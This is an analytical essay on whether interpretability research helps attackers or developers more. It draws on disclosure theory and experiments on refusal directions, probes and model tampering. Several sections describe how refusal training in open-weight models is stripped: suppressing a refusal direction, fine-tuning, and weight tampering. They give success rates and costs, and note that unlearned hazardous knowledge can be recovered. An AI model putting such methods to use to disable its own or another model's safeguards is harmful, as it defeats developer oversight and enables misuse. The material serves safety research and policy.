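# The Offense-Defense Balance of Interpretability Research

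## What attackers and developers can do with a model's internals

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. Its offense-defense balance is how much its findings help attackers defeat a model's safeguards, compared with how much they help developers maintain them. The same finding can help both. If a researcher works out how a chatbot recognizes a dangerous request, the developer learns what to protect, and anyone who has a copy of the chatbot learns what to tamper with. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the field's methods inherently dual-use.

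### Weights, activations and access

In practice, a language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Anyone who has the file can run, study and change the model. The model converts the text of a request into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each layer produces 4,096 activations for every word or fragment of a word.

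How much of a model's internals a person can see depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access, which is all an ordinary chatbot customer has, means choosing inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Intermediate forms include one that lets an outside auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. That restriction is important because a developer who ends an auditor's access has no way to take back a copy.

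A model's developer has white-box access to it, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) or steals weights the developer meant to keep private. Unlike stealing the weights, distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, needs only black-box access and does not reveal the original's weights or activations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by US agencies that six firms based in China had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

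Even a thief who has all of a model's weights has less access than its developer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and pipeline as part of white-box access, and the weights include neither. The developer also runs the deployed model, with its filters and monitors, and can see what users send it.

### Reading a request from its activations

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the request or the response from the model's activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes the usual method, which is to record the activations at a chosen layer on a few hundred labeled examples and fit a linear classifier to them. Running the probe takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so a developer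 can check every request with it.

One kind of probe requires little more than averaging. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of that training inside 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful instructions, then subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. The result, called the refusal direction, is like an arrow pointing from the requests a model answers toward the requests it refuses.

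A toy model with only two activations shows how the arrow works as a detector. Suppose that harmful requests produce activations of (3, 1) on average and harmless requests (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0). Only the direction matters, so we shorten the arrow to length one, which gives (1, 0). Now suppose a new request produces activations of (2.6, 4). To score it, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the arrow and add the results, which gives 2.6 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.6. The average harmful request scores 3 and the average harmless request scores 1, so we set the threshold halfway between them, at 2, and the detector flags the new request. The second activation, 4, is far from the average of 1 in both groups, but it has no effect on the score. A real detector does the same arithmetic with thousands of numbers, and changes at right angles to its arrow don't affect its score either.

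Such detectors mistakenly flag many harmless requests. The probes that Tsatsos trained flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studied harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. Its probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests with a threshold set on broader data. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through.

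Arditi and colleagues also found that interfering with the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses. This means that someone with the weights can intervene on the same direction that a developer can use as a detector.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification, however. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and related behavior, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model's activations along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style in which the model declined. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026),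 separated the recognition of harm from the act of refusing. In their experiments, a jailbreak, meaning an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, could suppress the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. If this holds widely, it favors developers, because a monitor could use the activations to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

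### Using the copy and attacking the service

A person who has a model's weights and wants to get around its safeguards may have either of two goals. Treating these goals as the same leads to errors in arguments about the offense-defense balance.

Someone with a copy of a capable model on their own computers may want its help with a crime, and for that they need it to stop refusing. The developer's filters and monitors don't apply to the copy, because they run on the developer's machines. The only safeguard that comes with the copy is its refusal training, which works through weights that the person can change.

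The attacker may instead use the copy to practice for an attack on the deployed model, which may have newer abilities or be connected to other people's data. The attacker develops an input on the copy, where all the activations are visible, and then sends it to the service like any other customer. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques, notes that an adversary who has taken a model can prepare and check attacks offline, where the work is hard to detect.

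A developer can retrain a deployed model to remove a weakness, but this can defend only against attacks on the service. Retraining may make the service differ enough from an attacker's copy of the model that inputs prepared on the copy fail on the service. It does not change the copy itself, which the holder can keep using indefinitely with its refusals removed. To hinder someone who only wants to use the copy, any safeguards that interpretability helps make harder to remove must be in the weights before they leave the developer's control.

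Further training does not always make an older copy of a model obsolete. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to later models that developers had built from the same bases. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Developers can therefore reuse a monitor made for an earlier model. The result also suggests that an attacker's knowledge of an older copy might stay useful after further training. That inference is weak because Tsatsos tested detectors, not attacks, and nobody had trained the later models to make their internals less like those of the base models.

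Most of the evidence on both aims comes from open-weight models because independent researchers can access them. Thieves do not publish their results, and companies that keep their weights private rarely let outsiders experiment on them. Stolen weights are nevertheless the greater concern. A developer that publishes a model's weights can assume that some users will strip its safeguards, and can test beforehand what the model would do without them. If the weights are private, the developer may be relying on filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts, none of which work on a stolen copy. The copy is also likely to be closely related to a model that many people are using at the time, so attackers can practice on it. Findings from open-weight models apply to stolen ones only to the extent that the private model works in a similar way inside.

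### How much a reader of activations could learn in late 2026

Until recently, no one could read most of what goes on inside a language model, which limited what attackers and developers could do with it in practice. The obvious unit to read is the neuron, a single computing element within a layer. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The prevailing explanation, known as superposition, was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into units that are easier to interpret.

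Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, who helped start the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two poles may mean different things. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and grants that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

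In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) disagree with earlier work partly because they examined what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John." Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They report that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for related concepts, so a person can still interpret them.

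Reading a model's internals is also becoming automated. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

None of this amounts to understanding a whole model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied and raised prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that there is little to interpret at any one moment. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open-weight models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or fragment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000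 in the largest. Even someone who knew what each of those 286,000 neurons does would still have to work out what they do together. The study measured how many neurons matter, not whether people can understand them, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% estimate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on private models, though at least some of the techniques probably do. Meanwhile, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of models to nearer-term safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

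### Cheaper reading and the measure of a gain

A partial understanding of a model's internals is enough to reduce the work of monitoring or attacking it. Training a sparse autoencoder takes computing power and training a probe takes labeled examples, but neurons are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open-weight models based on descriptions and on what the neurons contribute to the output, without any further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. With access to the weights, a developer can build a monitor or trace a fault with less work, and an attacker can more easily find the parts that matter for a safeguard.

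Another result in the same study shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had put through "unlearning," training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers need to know this before relying on such a method, but anyone with the weights can also learn from it that the knowledge may still be recoverable.

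Attackers and developers may not gain equally from a finding about a model's internals, because each gains only what the finding adds to the options it already had. Other researchers had already used fine-tuning to get past the safeguards of open-weight models in 2023, before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. An attacker's gain from interpretability is therefore only what it adds to fine-tuning, perhaps a lower cost or less damage to the model's other abilities. Developers also have alternatives. In Tsatsos's experiments, a classifier that saw only the text of a prompt scored 0.03 to 0.20 lower than the probes on an independent set of prompts, where the score is the probability of ranking a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Access to the activations contributed only that difference.

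## What theories of disclosure predict

Locksmiths, biologists and software engineers have long disputed whether publishing a weakness helps the people who would exploit it more than those who would fix it. The dispute reached AI in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI. They list the factors that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders, and argue that the balance of these factors varies by field.

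Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. They did not write about interpretability, and applying their factors to it requires distinguishing two kinds of finding. One is a general method for reading activations, such as probing, which works on any model whose activations a person can record. The other is the location of one model's refusal mechanism, such as its refusal direction and the layers where it acts.

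### What each side would know anyway

Publishing a result changes little for attackers who would have learned it anyway, which they may do through their own research or from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude an argument that researchers sometimes add, that a rival group will soon publish the same result. They tell researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because a state may be able to redo research that many other attackers cannot.

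Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A publication can give them an insight to build a defense on, or it can just alert them to a danger. An alert is very useful if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed the one described, but useless if there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology.

Large AI developers employ interpretability researchers and have full access to their own models, so they are more likely than most attackers to discover a general method for reading models' internals. On this factor alone, publishing such a method favors attackers, because the largest developers might soon have found it anyway. Smaller developers without research teams also benefit.

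Once a method for locating a model's refusal mechanism is public, anyone with a set of example requests can find the mechanism in any open-weight model that works the same way. Announcing its location in one model therefore saves attackers and defenders only a little work. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendation to judge a line of research by the methods likely to grow out of it, not by the limits of a single paper. For example, some critics of OpenAI's caution thought GPT-2 would be of little use for propaganda because its text was hard to direct, but later research began to remove that limit.

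### Which attackers can use the knowledge

Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

Suppose attackers are ranked by skill from 1 to 10, and using a published method takes a skill of 5 while inventing it takes 8. Publication then helps only attackers at 5, 6 and 7, because those below 5 cannot use the method and those at 8 and above could have invented it themselves. Releasing a tool that someone with a skill of 2 can operate would help everyone from 2 to 7. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, publication would also help nearly every skilled attacker.

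The form of a publication affects who benefits from it. A scientific insight mainly helps capable people who had nearly reached it. Code helps less capable people, since experts could have written it from the paper. Trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

To exploit an interpretability finding, an attacker needs white-box access to the model as well as skill. Most people who would like to misuse a private model lack that access, so the location of its refusal mechanism is useless to them. With an open-weight model, anyone with moderate skill can use the same kind of knowledge, and many more people can once somebody has turned it into a tool.

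Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how easily defensive knowledge can be used for attack, and the reverse. Nuclear engineering is their extreme example of knowledge that is hard to convert, since a uranium centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Interpretability is close to the other extreme, since the refusal direction is useful for both monitoring and attack.

Releasing a detector can help attackers evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to detect such text. When they filtered Grover's articles through their detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as one reason not to make a detection system freely available. The same reasoning applies to probes. An attacker learns less from a general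 account of how probes work than from the particular probe a developer relies on, so a developer can share the method and keep the probe private.

### Whether a repair exists and how it spreads

The other factors concern defenders alone. One is how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication. A general method for reading models attracts researchers who have no stake in any particular model, because what they learn may carry over to the next one. Publishing the location of one model's refusal mechanism mainly prompts work by that model's developer.

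Having more people work on a defense helps only if an effective solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental to the system or could be removed by a fairly superficial change, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense. Knowing where a model's refusal mechanism is located doesn't answer the first question. Refusal may depend on a single direction because of how developers currently train models to refuse, in which case different training could spread it out. Or networks may tend to represent such decisions compactly, so that an attacker with the weights will find a new direction after every repair. A general method for locating the mechanism at least lets a developer check, after retraining, which of these has happened. Developers can detect attacks on a model they run as a service, because they see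 the requests, but not on a copy that someone else runs.

Finally, a solution has to reach the systems that need it. In the framework, this is easiest when one party can make the change centrally, such as by updating a website's code. It is hardest when large numbers of people must make the change themselves, especially to hardware or social habits. A developer can easily deploy a repair to a model on its own servers, but it effectively cannot spread the repair to copies that other people hold, because a holder who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install it.

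Given these factors, either finding can favor attackers or defenders, depending on the situation. Knowing where a refusal mechanism is located can favor the developer of a deployed model who has a working fix, but the same knowledge favors an attacker who has downloaded a copy of the model.

### Why software seemed safer than AI

Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing each lock. Some viruses are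 hard to vaccinate against, and vaccines are the main way that publishing research on a virus could protect people.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was more like these harder cases, because it imitates people and so exploits the ways people deal with one another. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This exploits people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and cannot be patched. Even if software could detect artificial voices, it might be impractical, because it could require monitoring ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real speakers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

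This pessimism depends on the weakness being in society, but a refusal mechanism is in the model, and a developer that runs its own model can change it for every user at once. Interpretability findings about a deployed model are therefore closer to software vulnerabilities than to voice impersonation on the factor that worried Shevlane and Dafoe most. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that offense has an advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than a comprehensive defense. That argument applies less to a company repairing its own service, which needs little coordination.

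The comparison with software has limits, even for a deployed model. A programmer can often point to the faulty line of code and show that the new line is correct. Retraining a model changes many weights at once, and nobody can yet read the result well enough to prove that the weakness is gone. An attacker who gets through may use the model's help for fraud or disinformation. Repairing the model makes that help harder to obtain, but the people targeted are still as hard to protect as they were in 2020.

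In one respect, a hosted model is now easier to defend than installed software. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, warns that AI systems are good at working out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so users must install patches immediately. Many users cannot do this. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on AI and software security, notes that some industrial and household devices rarely or never receive updates. When a developer repairs a hosted model, users don't have to install anything and attackers have no patch to examine. Open-weight models lack both advantages, because the old version stays in circulation after the developer publishes a repaired one, and anyone can compare the two.

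### Sparse and dense weaknesses

Repairing a weakness does little good if an attacker can easily find another. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains that the answer matters because removing one flaw out of six is a clear improvement, while removing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference.

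Ten years before Schneier's question, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), had worked out what density implies for disclosure. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and must decide whether to report it. If the researcher does, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into the machines of everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the cost of this public exploitation C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case a few attackers exploit the flaw in private, at a cost C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

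p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose public exploitation does 100 units of damage and private exploitation does 25. Reporting a flaw then reduces expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery is above 100/125, or 80%. If software has many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one, and reporting does net harm. Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out in four operating systems of the time and found no clear decline in the discovery rate. The interpretation of the data most favorable to disclosure gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years.

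C_pub was high in Rescorla's analysis because users patched slowly. If the developer of a deployed model repairs its service before anyone publishes the weakness, and the repair works, C_pub for the service falls to almost nothing. With a C_pub of 1 instead of 100, the inequality in the example above requires only a 1/26 chance of rediscovery, or about 4%. Open-weight and stolen copies have no fix to install, so publication adds attackers and protects nobody. Rescorla's argument against disclosure therefore applies more strongly to these copies than to the software it was about.

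Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, disputed the claim that rediscovery is rare. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14, or 7.7%, had more than one independent finder, counting only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was preparing its patch. Ozment also found signs that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was shrinking, though a later analysis with more data found a slower decline. Ozment lists the use of similar tools among the likely reasons for rediscovery. Likewise in interpretability, if a developer and a thief apply the same published method to the same weights, they will probably find many of the same weaknesses, and the developer's repairs to the service will then address much of what the thief has learned.

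AI has since made software flaws much easier to search for. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in its November 2026 update and more than 1,400 in October, up from about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). One of the company's AI systems also rediscovered 96% of the known flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another (Security Boulevard, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record*, 2026). Rediscovery at that rate would overturn Rescorla's assumption, at least for flaws like those people had already found.

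Sources still disagree about whether the supply of vulnerabilities will run out. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that an AI model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and argues that the total is finite. Schneier expects the number of flaws found to rise further and then fall. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* estimates that the same model, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. By contrast, *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a formal proof that code can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities, and notes that new code keeps adding more. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests that the two views can be reconciled, because intensive work can make flaws scarce in one important program even if the world's software as a whole has an endless supply.

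A large AI model resembles such a program in being a single system with a well-funded owner, but a reason Mozilla gives for its optimism does not apply to it. Firefox has a modular design meant to let people reason about whether it is correct. Nobody designed the inside of a language model that way, and its possible inputs are practically unlimited. The recent evidence that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought narrows this difference somewhat, but it does not show that anyone could list all the inputs that defeat a safeguard.

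Testers can estimate how dense a model's weaknesses are without finding them all. Geer recommends borrowing a technique that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch carry the mark. If one team of testers finds 40 weaknesses in a model, another finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 10, or 200. If only one appears on both, the estimate is 2,000. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same tools would find too many of the same weaknesses, which would make weaknesses look sparser than they are.

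### Repairs to a shared cause

Counting weaknesses one at a time also assumes that developers fix them one at a time, but interpretability may let them fix many at once. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to find any of a model's weaknesses. Fixing 5 weaknesses blocks half of the attacker's discoveries if there are 10 in total, but only 0.05% if there are 10,000. Now suppose that 40% of the weaknesses share a cause inside the model. Fixing that cause blocks 40% of the attacker's discoveries whether the total is 10 or 10,000.

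That is a large gain over fixing five weaknesses out of 10,000, but it may not stop a persistent attacker. If 60% of the weaknesses an attacker finds still work, the attacker must find about 1.7 on average (1/0.6) to get one that works, up from one before the repair. A repair that blocked 99% would raise the average to 100. How much either repair helps depends on how much effort or money each attempt takes, and on whether the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

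Rescorla's conclusion in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* applies to the routine publication of new instances of known types of flaw. The paper allows that work on new classes of vulnerability, automatic discovery and defenses may well be worthwhile. In a 2004 email exchange about the paper, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security told Rescorla that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes, builds a theory and finds conclusive solutions. Unlike a list of jailbreaks, an interpretability finding that explains why many jailbreaks work would be a theory in this sense.

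Attackers can use a common cause too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that a patch for one flaw may reveal that a program is open to a class of attacks, and that attackers may then find others in the class before the vendor does. In the illustration, someone who learns of the common cause before it is repaired can use it to look for 40% of the model's weaknesses. Making the repair before attackers learn of the problem therefore matters more for a common cause than for a single jailbreak, and the developer gains more from hearing of it first.

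Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions have similar effects, which suggests that many kinds of refusal depend on shared mechanisms. Refusal is therefore a plausible place to look for a common cause of jailbreaks. But the finding doesn't show that many jailbreaks have the same cause, or that a developer can strengthen the shared mechanisms without making the model refuse harmless requests. Only experiments with repairs can establish either claim.

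### General methods and single phenomena

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that many kinds of interpretability research have a "defender's advantage," and that general methods have it most clearly. The idea comes from biosecurity, where masks, better ventilation and broad-spectrum vaccines protect people without requiring anyone to create a new danger. Hobbhahn compared these measures to a general way of tracing how networks compute their answers, but argued that a very detailed understanding of one phenomenon may have almost no defender's advantage. Hobbhahn's example was an analysis of "grokking," in which a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples. Such an analysis might someday help developers build more powerful models. A commenter objected that research on toy models is far from the most advanced systems, and that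 any such effect would be indirect and hard to predict.

Hobbhahn compared alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with capabilities (making them more powerful). Comparing repair with attack can give a different answer. Knowing the location of one model's refusal mechanism barely advances capabilities, so it would cause little concern on Hobbhahn's terms, but a person with the weights can use it to disable a safeguard. An insight into how networks learn might worry Hobbhahn considerably, yet not help anyone get past a refusal.

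Part of the argument still holds for interpretability. A developer can use a general method for reading a model's internals to monitor requests, to check whether training has really removed dangerous knowledge, and to examine each new model before release. Someone who only wants a copy of a model to stop refusing needs the method for that one purpose, and could use fine-tuning instead. But knowledge of one refusal mechanism stays useful for longer to the holder of a copy, which never changes, than to the developer, who may replace the model within months.

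A general interpretability method produces the kind of detailed knowledge that Hobbhahn was unsure about publishing, and can do this for every model whose weights are available. Generality increases what both attackers and defenders can gain, but which side gains more depends on access and on whether repairs work. For doubtful cases, Hobbhahn suggested sharing results with a selected group instead of publishing them. That suits the location of a weakness in one private model, where the developer is the only defender who can act on the information, but it suits a general method less well because defenders who never hear of the method cannot use it.

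## Experiments on what attackers gain

To measure what attackers gain from interpretability, researchers have to compare an attack based on insight into a model's internals with the best attack that needs no such insight, and give both the same computing time, data and skill. If the first succeeds on 80% of requests and the second on 78%, interpretability has added two percentage points.

The simpler attack may still use the weights. Fine-tuning changes them directly, and some automated jailbreak searches use them to find promising changes to an input. Neither requires understanding how the model refuses. If an informed attack beats one with only black-box access, the difference may therefore come from having the weights rather than from understanding them.

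What interpretability should be compared with also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a copy of a model to stop refusing requests, the main alternative is fine-tuning. If the attacker is preparing inputs to use against a deployed model, the main alternative is an automated search that doesn't use the model's internal representation of refusal.

### Removing refusals from a copy

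Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public test set before any intervention. When the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused even harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Changing the direction therefore causes refusal to change.

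The models kept most of their general ability. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. One exception was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 48% to 42%. All 13 models also scored 1 to 6 points lower on a test of truthfulness. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

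Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the models, Llama-3 8B, to stop refusing, which allows a direct comparison:

| Version of Llama-3 8B | Harmful requests refused | Answers judged safe | Prediction error on the model's own ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning removed the safeguard slightly more thoroughly but also disturbed the model's ordinary answers more. However, the fine-tuned model had the lowest error of the three on a separate set of standard instructions and answers. The training took about 10 minutes on one high-end chip.

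Interpretability mostly saved attackers preparation. Fine-tuning required 243 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, and the researchers note that assembling good examples takes real effort. Suppressing the direction required harmful requests but no answers, and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers concluded that their method makes misuse only marginally easier, and the results in the table support this. An attacker who could already fine-tune a model gained a cheaper and simpler way to get about the same result.

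The same study compared the method with searches for jailbreak inputs, and the results varied by model. On two Qwen models, suppressing the direction succeeded on 79% and 84% of requests, about as often as a search run separately for each request. On three Llama-2 models, suppression succeeded on 4% to 23% of requests, compared with 28% to 36% for the search. These tests included the developer's system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's request. Without it, suppression succeeded on 61% to 80% of requests to the Llama-2 models. These higher figures are the relevant ones for anyone running a copy of the model, who can leave the system prompt out. However, the study does not report how the searches performed without the system prompt, and they might also have done better.

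Later work found the effect in other models, though its strength varied. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), suppressing each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly worded harmful requests in all 12 models tested.

If newer models represented refusal differently, the finding would become less useful to attackers. The developer of a rival method, which optimizes changes to the weights without estimating a refusal direction, reported that direction-based removal increasingly fails on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights. Young gave every method the same prompts and nominal search budget, so the methods were compared at roughly equal effort.

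Neither method stayed equally effective across the newer models. After direction-based removal, the newer model of a pair refused from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than the older one. After the rival method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. The rival method lost less effectiveness than direction-based removal on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but more on the newer Qwen models. Young ran the rival method only once per model, and only one change, the increase for direction-based removal on OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The rival method is also an imperfect control, because it too works on the model's internal computations. Still, an attacker can use it to remove refusals without assuming that they depend on a direction, and on some models it may work better.

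### What an attacker can do without understanding the model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how much attackers gain from access to a model's weights without interpretability. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B and saved several versions from each. Together with a publicly released model, this gave them 65 models. They also tested nine fine-tuned models made by others, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Of their 11 attacks, five searched for adversarial inputs and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations or changing its weights.

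Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. The most effective input attack raised the scores only to between 27% and 39%. For seven of the methods, the most effective form of tampering raised the scores to between 57% and 71%, so much of the knowledge was still there. For the eighth, tampering raised the score only to 36%, but the method had left the model barely able to write fluently.

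Plain fine-tuning was the strongest attack in this benchmark, so it is the option that an interpretability-based attack on a copy of a model has to beat. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two forms of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Safety Institute also supplied a private attack whose details most of the researchers did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. Attacks on activations behaved more like input attacks and tended to succeed on the same models. They did not rely on interpretability, because an optimization procedure found the disturbances without anyone having to know what the activations meant.

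Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in which attacks worked on which models. Their results can be arranged in a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks, where each entry is the rise in the biology score. If the attacks had nothing in common, describing one model's row would take 11 numbers, but three numbers per model captured 89% of the variation. They call this small set of underlying quantities a "robustness subspace." It is a pattern in the test results, unlike the refusal direction, which is inside the model.

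The researchers take the pattern to mean that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, fixing a shared cause might block several attacks at once, and an attack designed with interpretability might exploit a weakness that other attacks already reach. However, the statistics do not identify the mechanism. Every model in the benchmark also derives from Llama-3 8B, which may make the attacks look more alike than they would across unrelated models.

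A newer benchmark, *TamperBench* (2026), also found little resistance to tampering. After malicious tampering, an undefended Llama-3 8B refused 10% of harmful requests on average. Four versions with added defenses refused roughly 9% to 13%, and a fifth version refused 38%. As long as ordinary tampering defeats most defenses, interpretability can do little to make attacks on a copy of a model more successful, though it can still reduce the resources they require.

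### Searching for jailbreaks with and without internals

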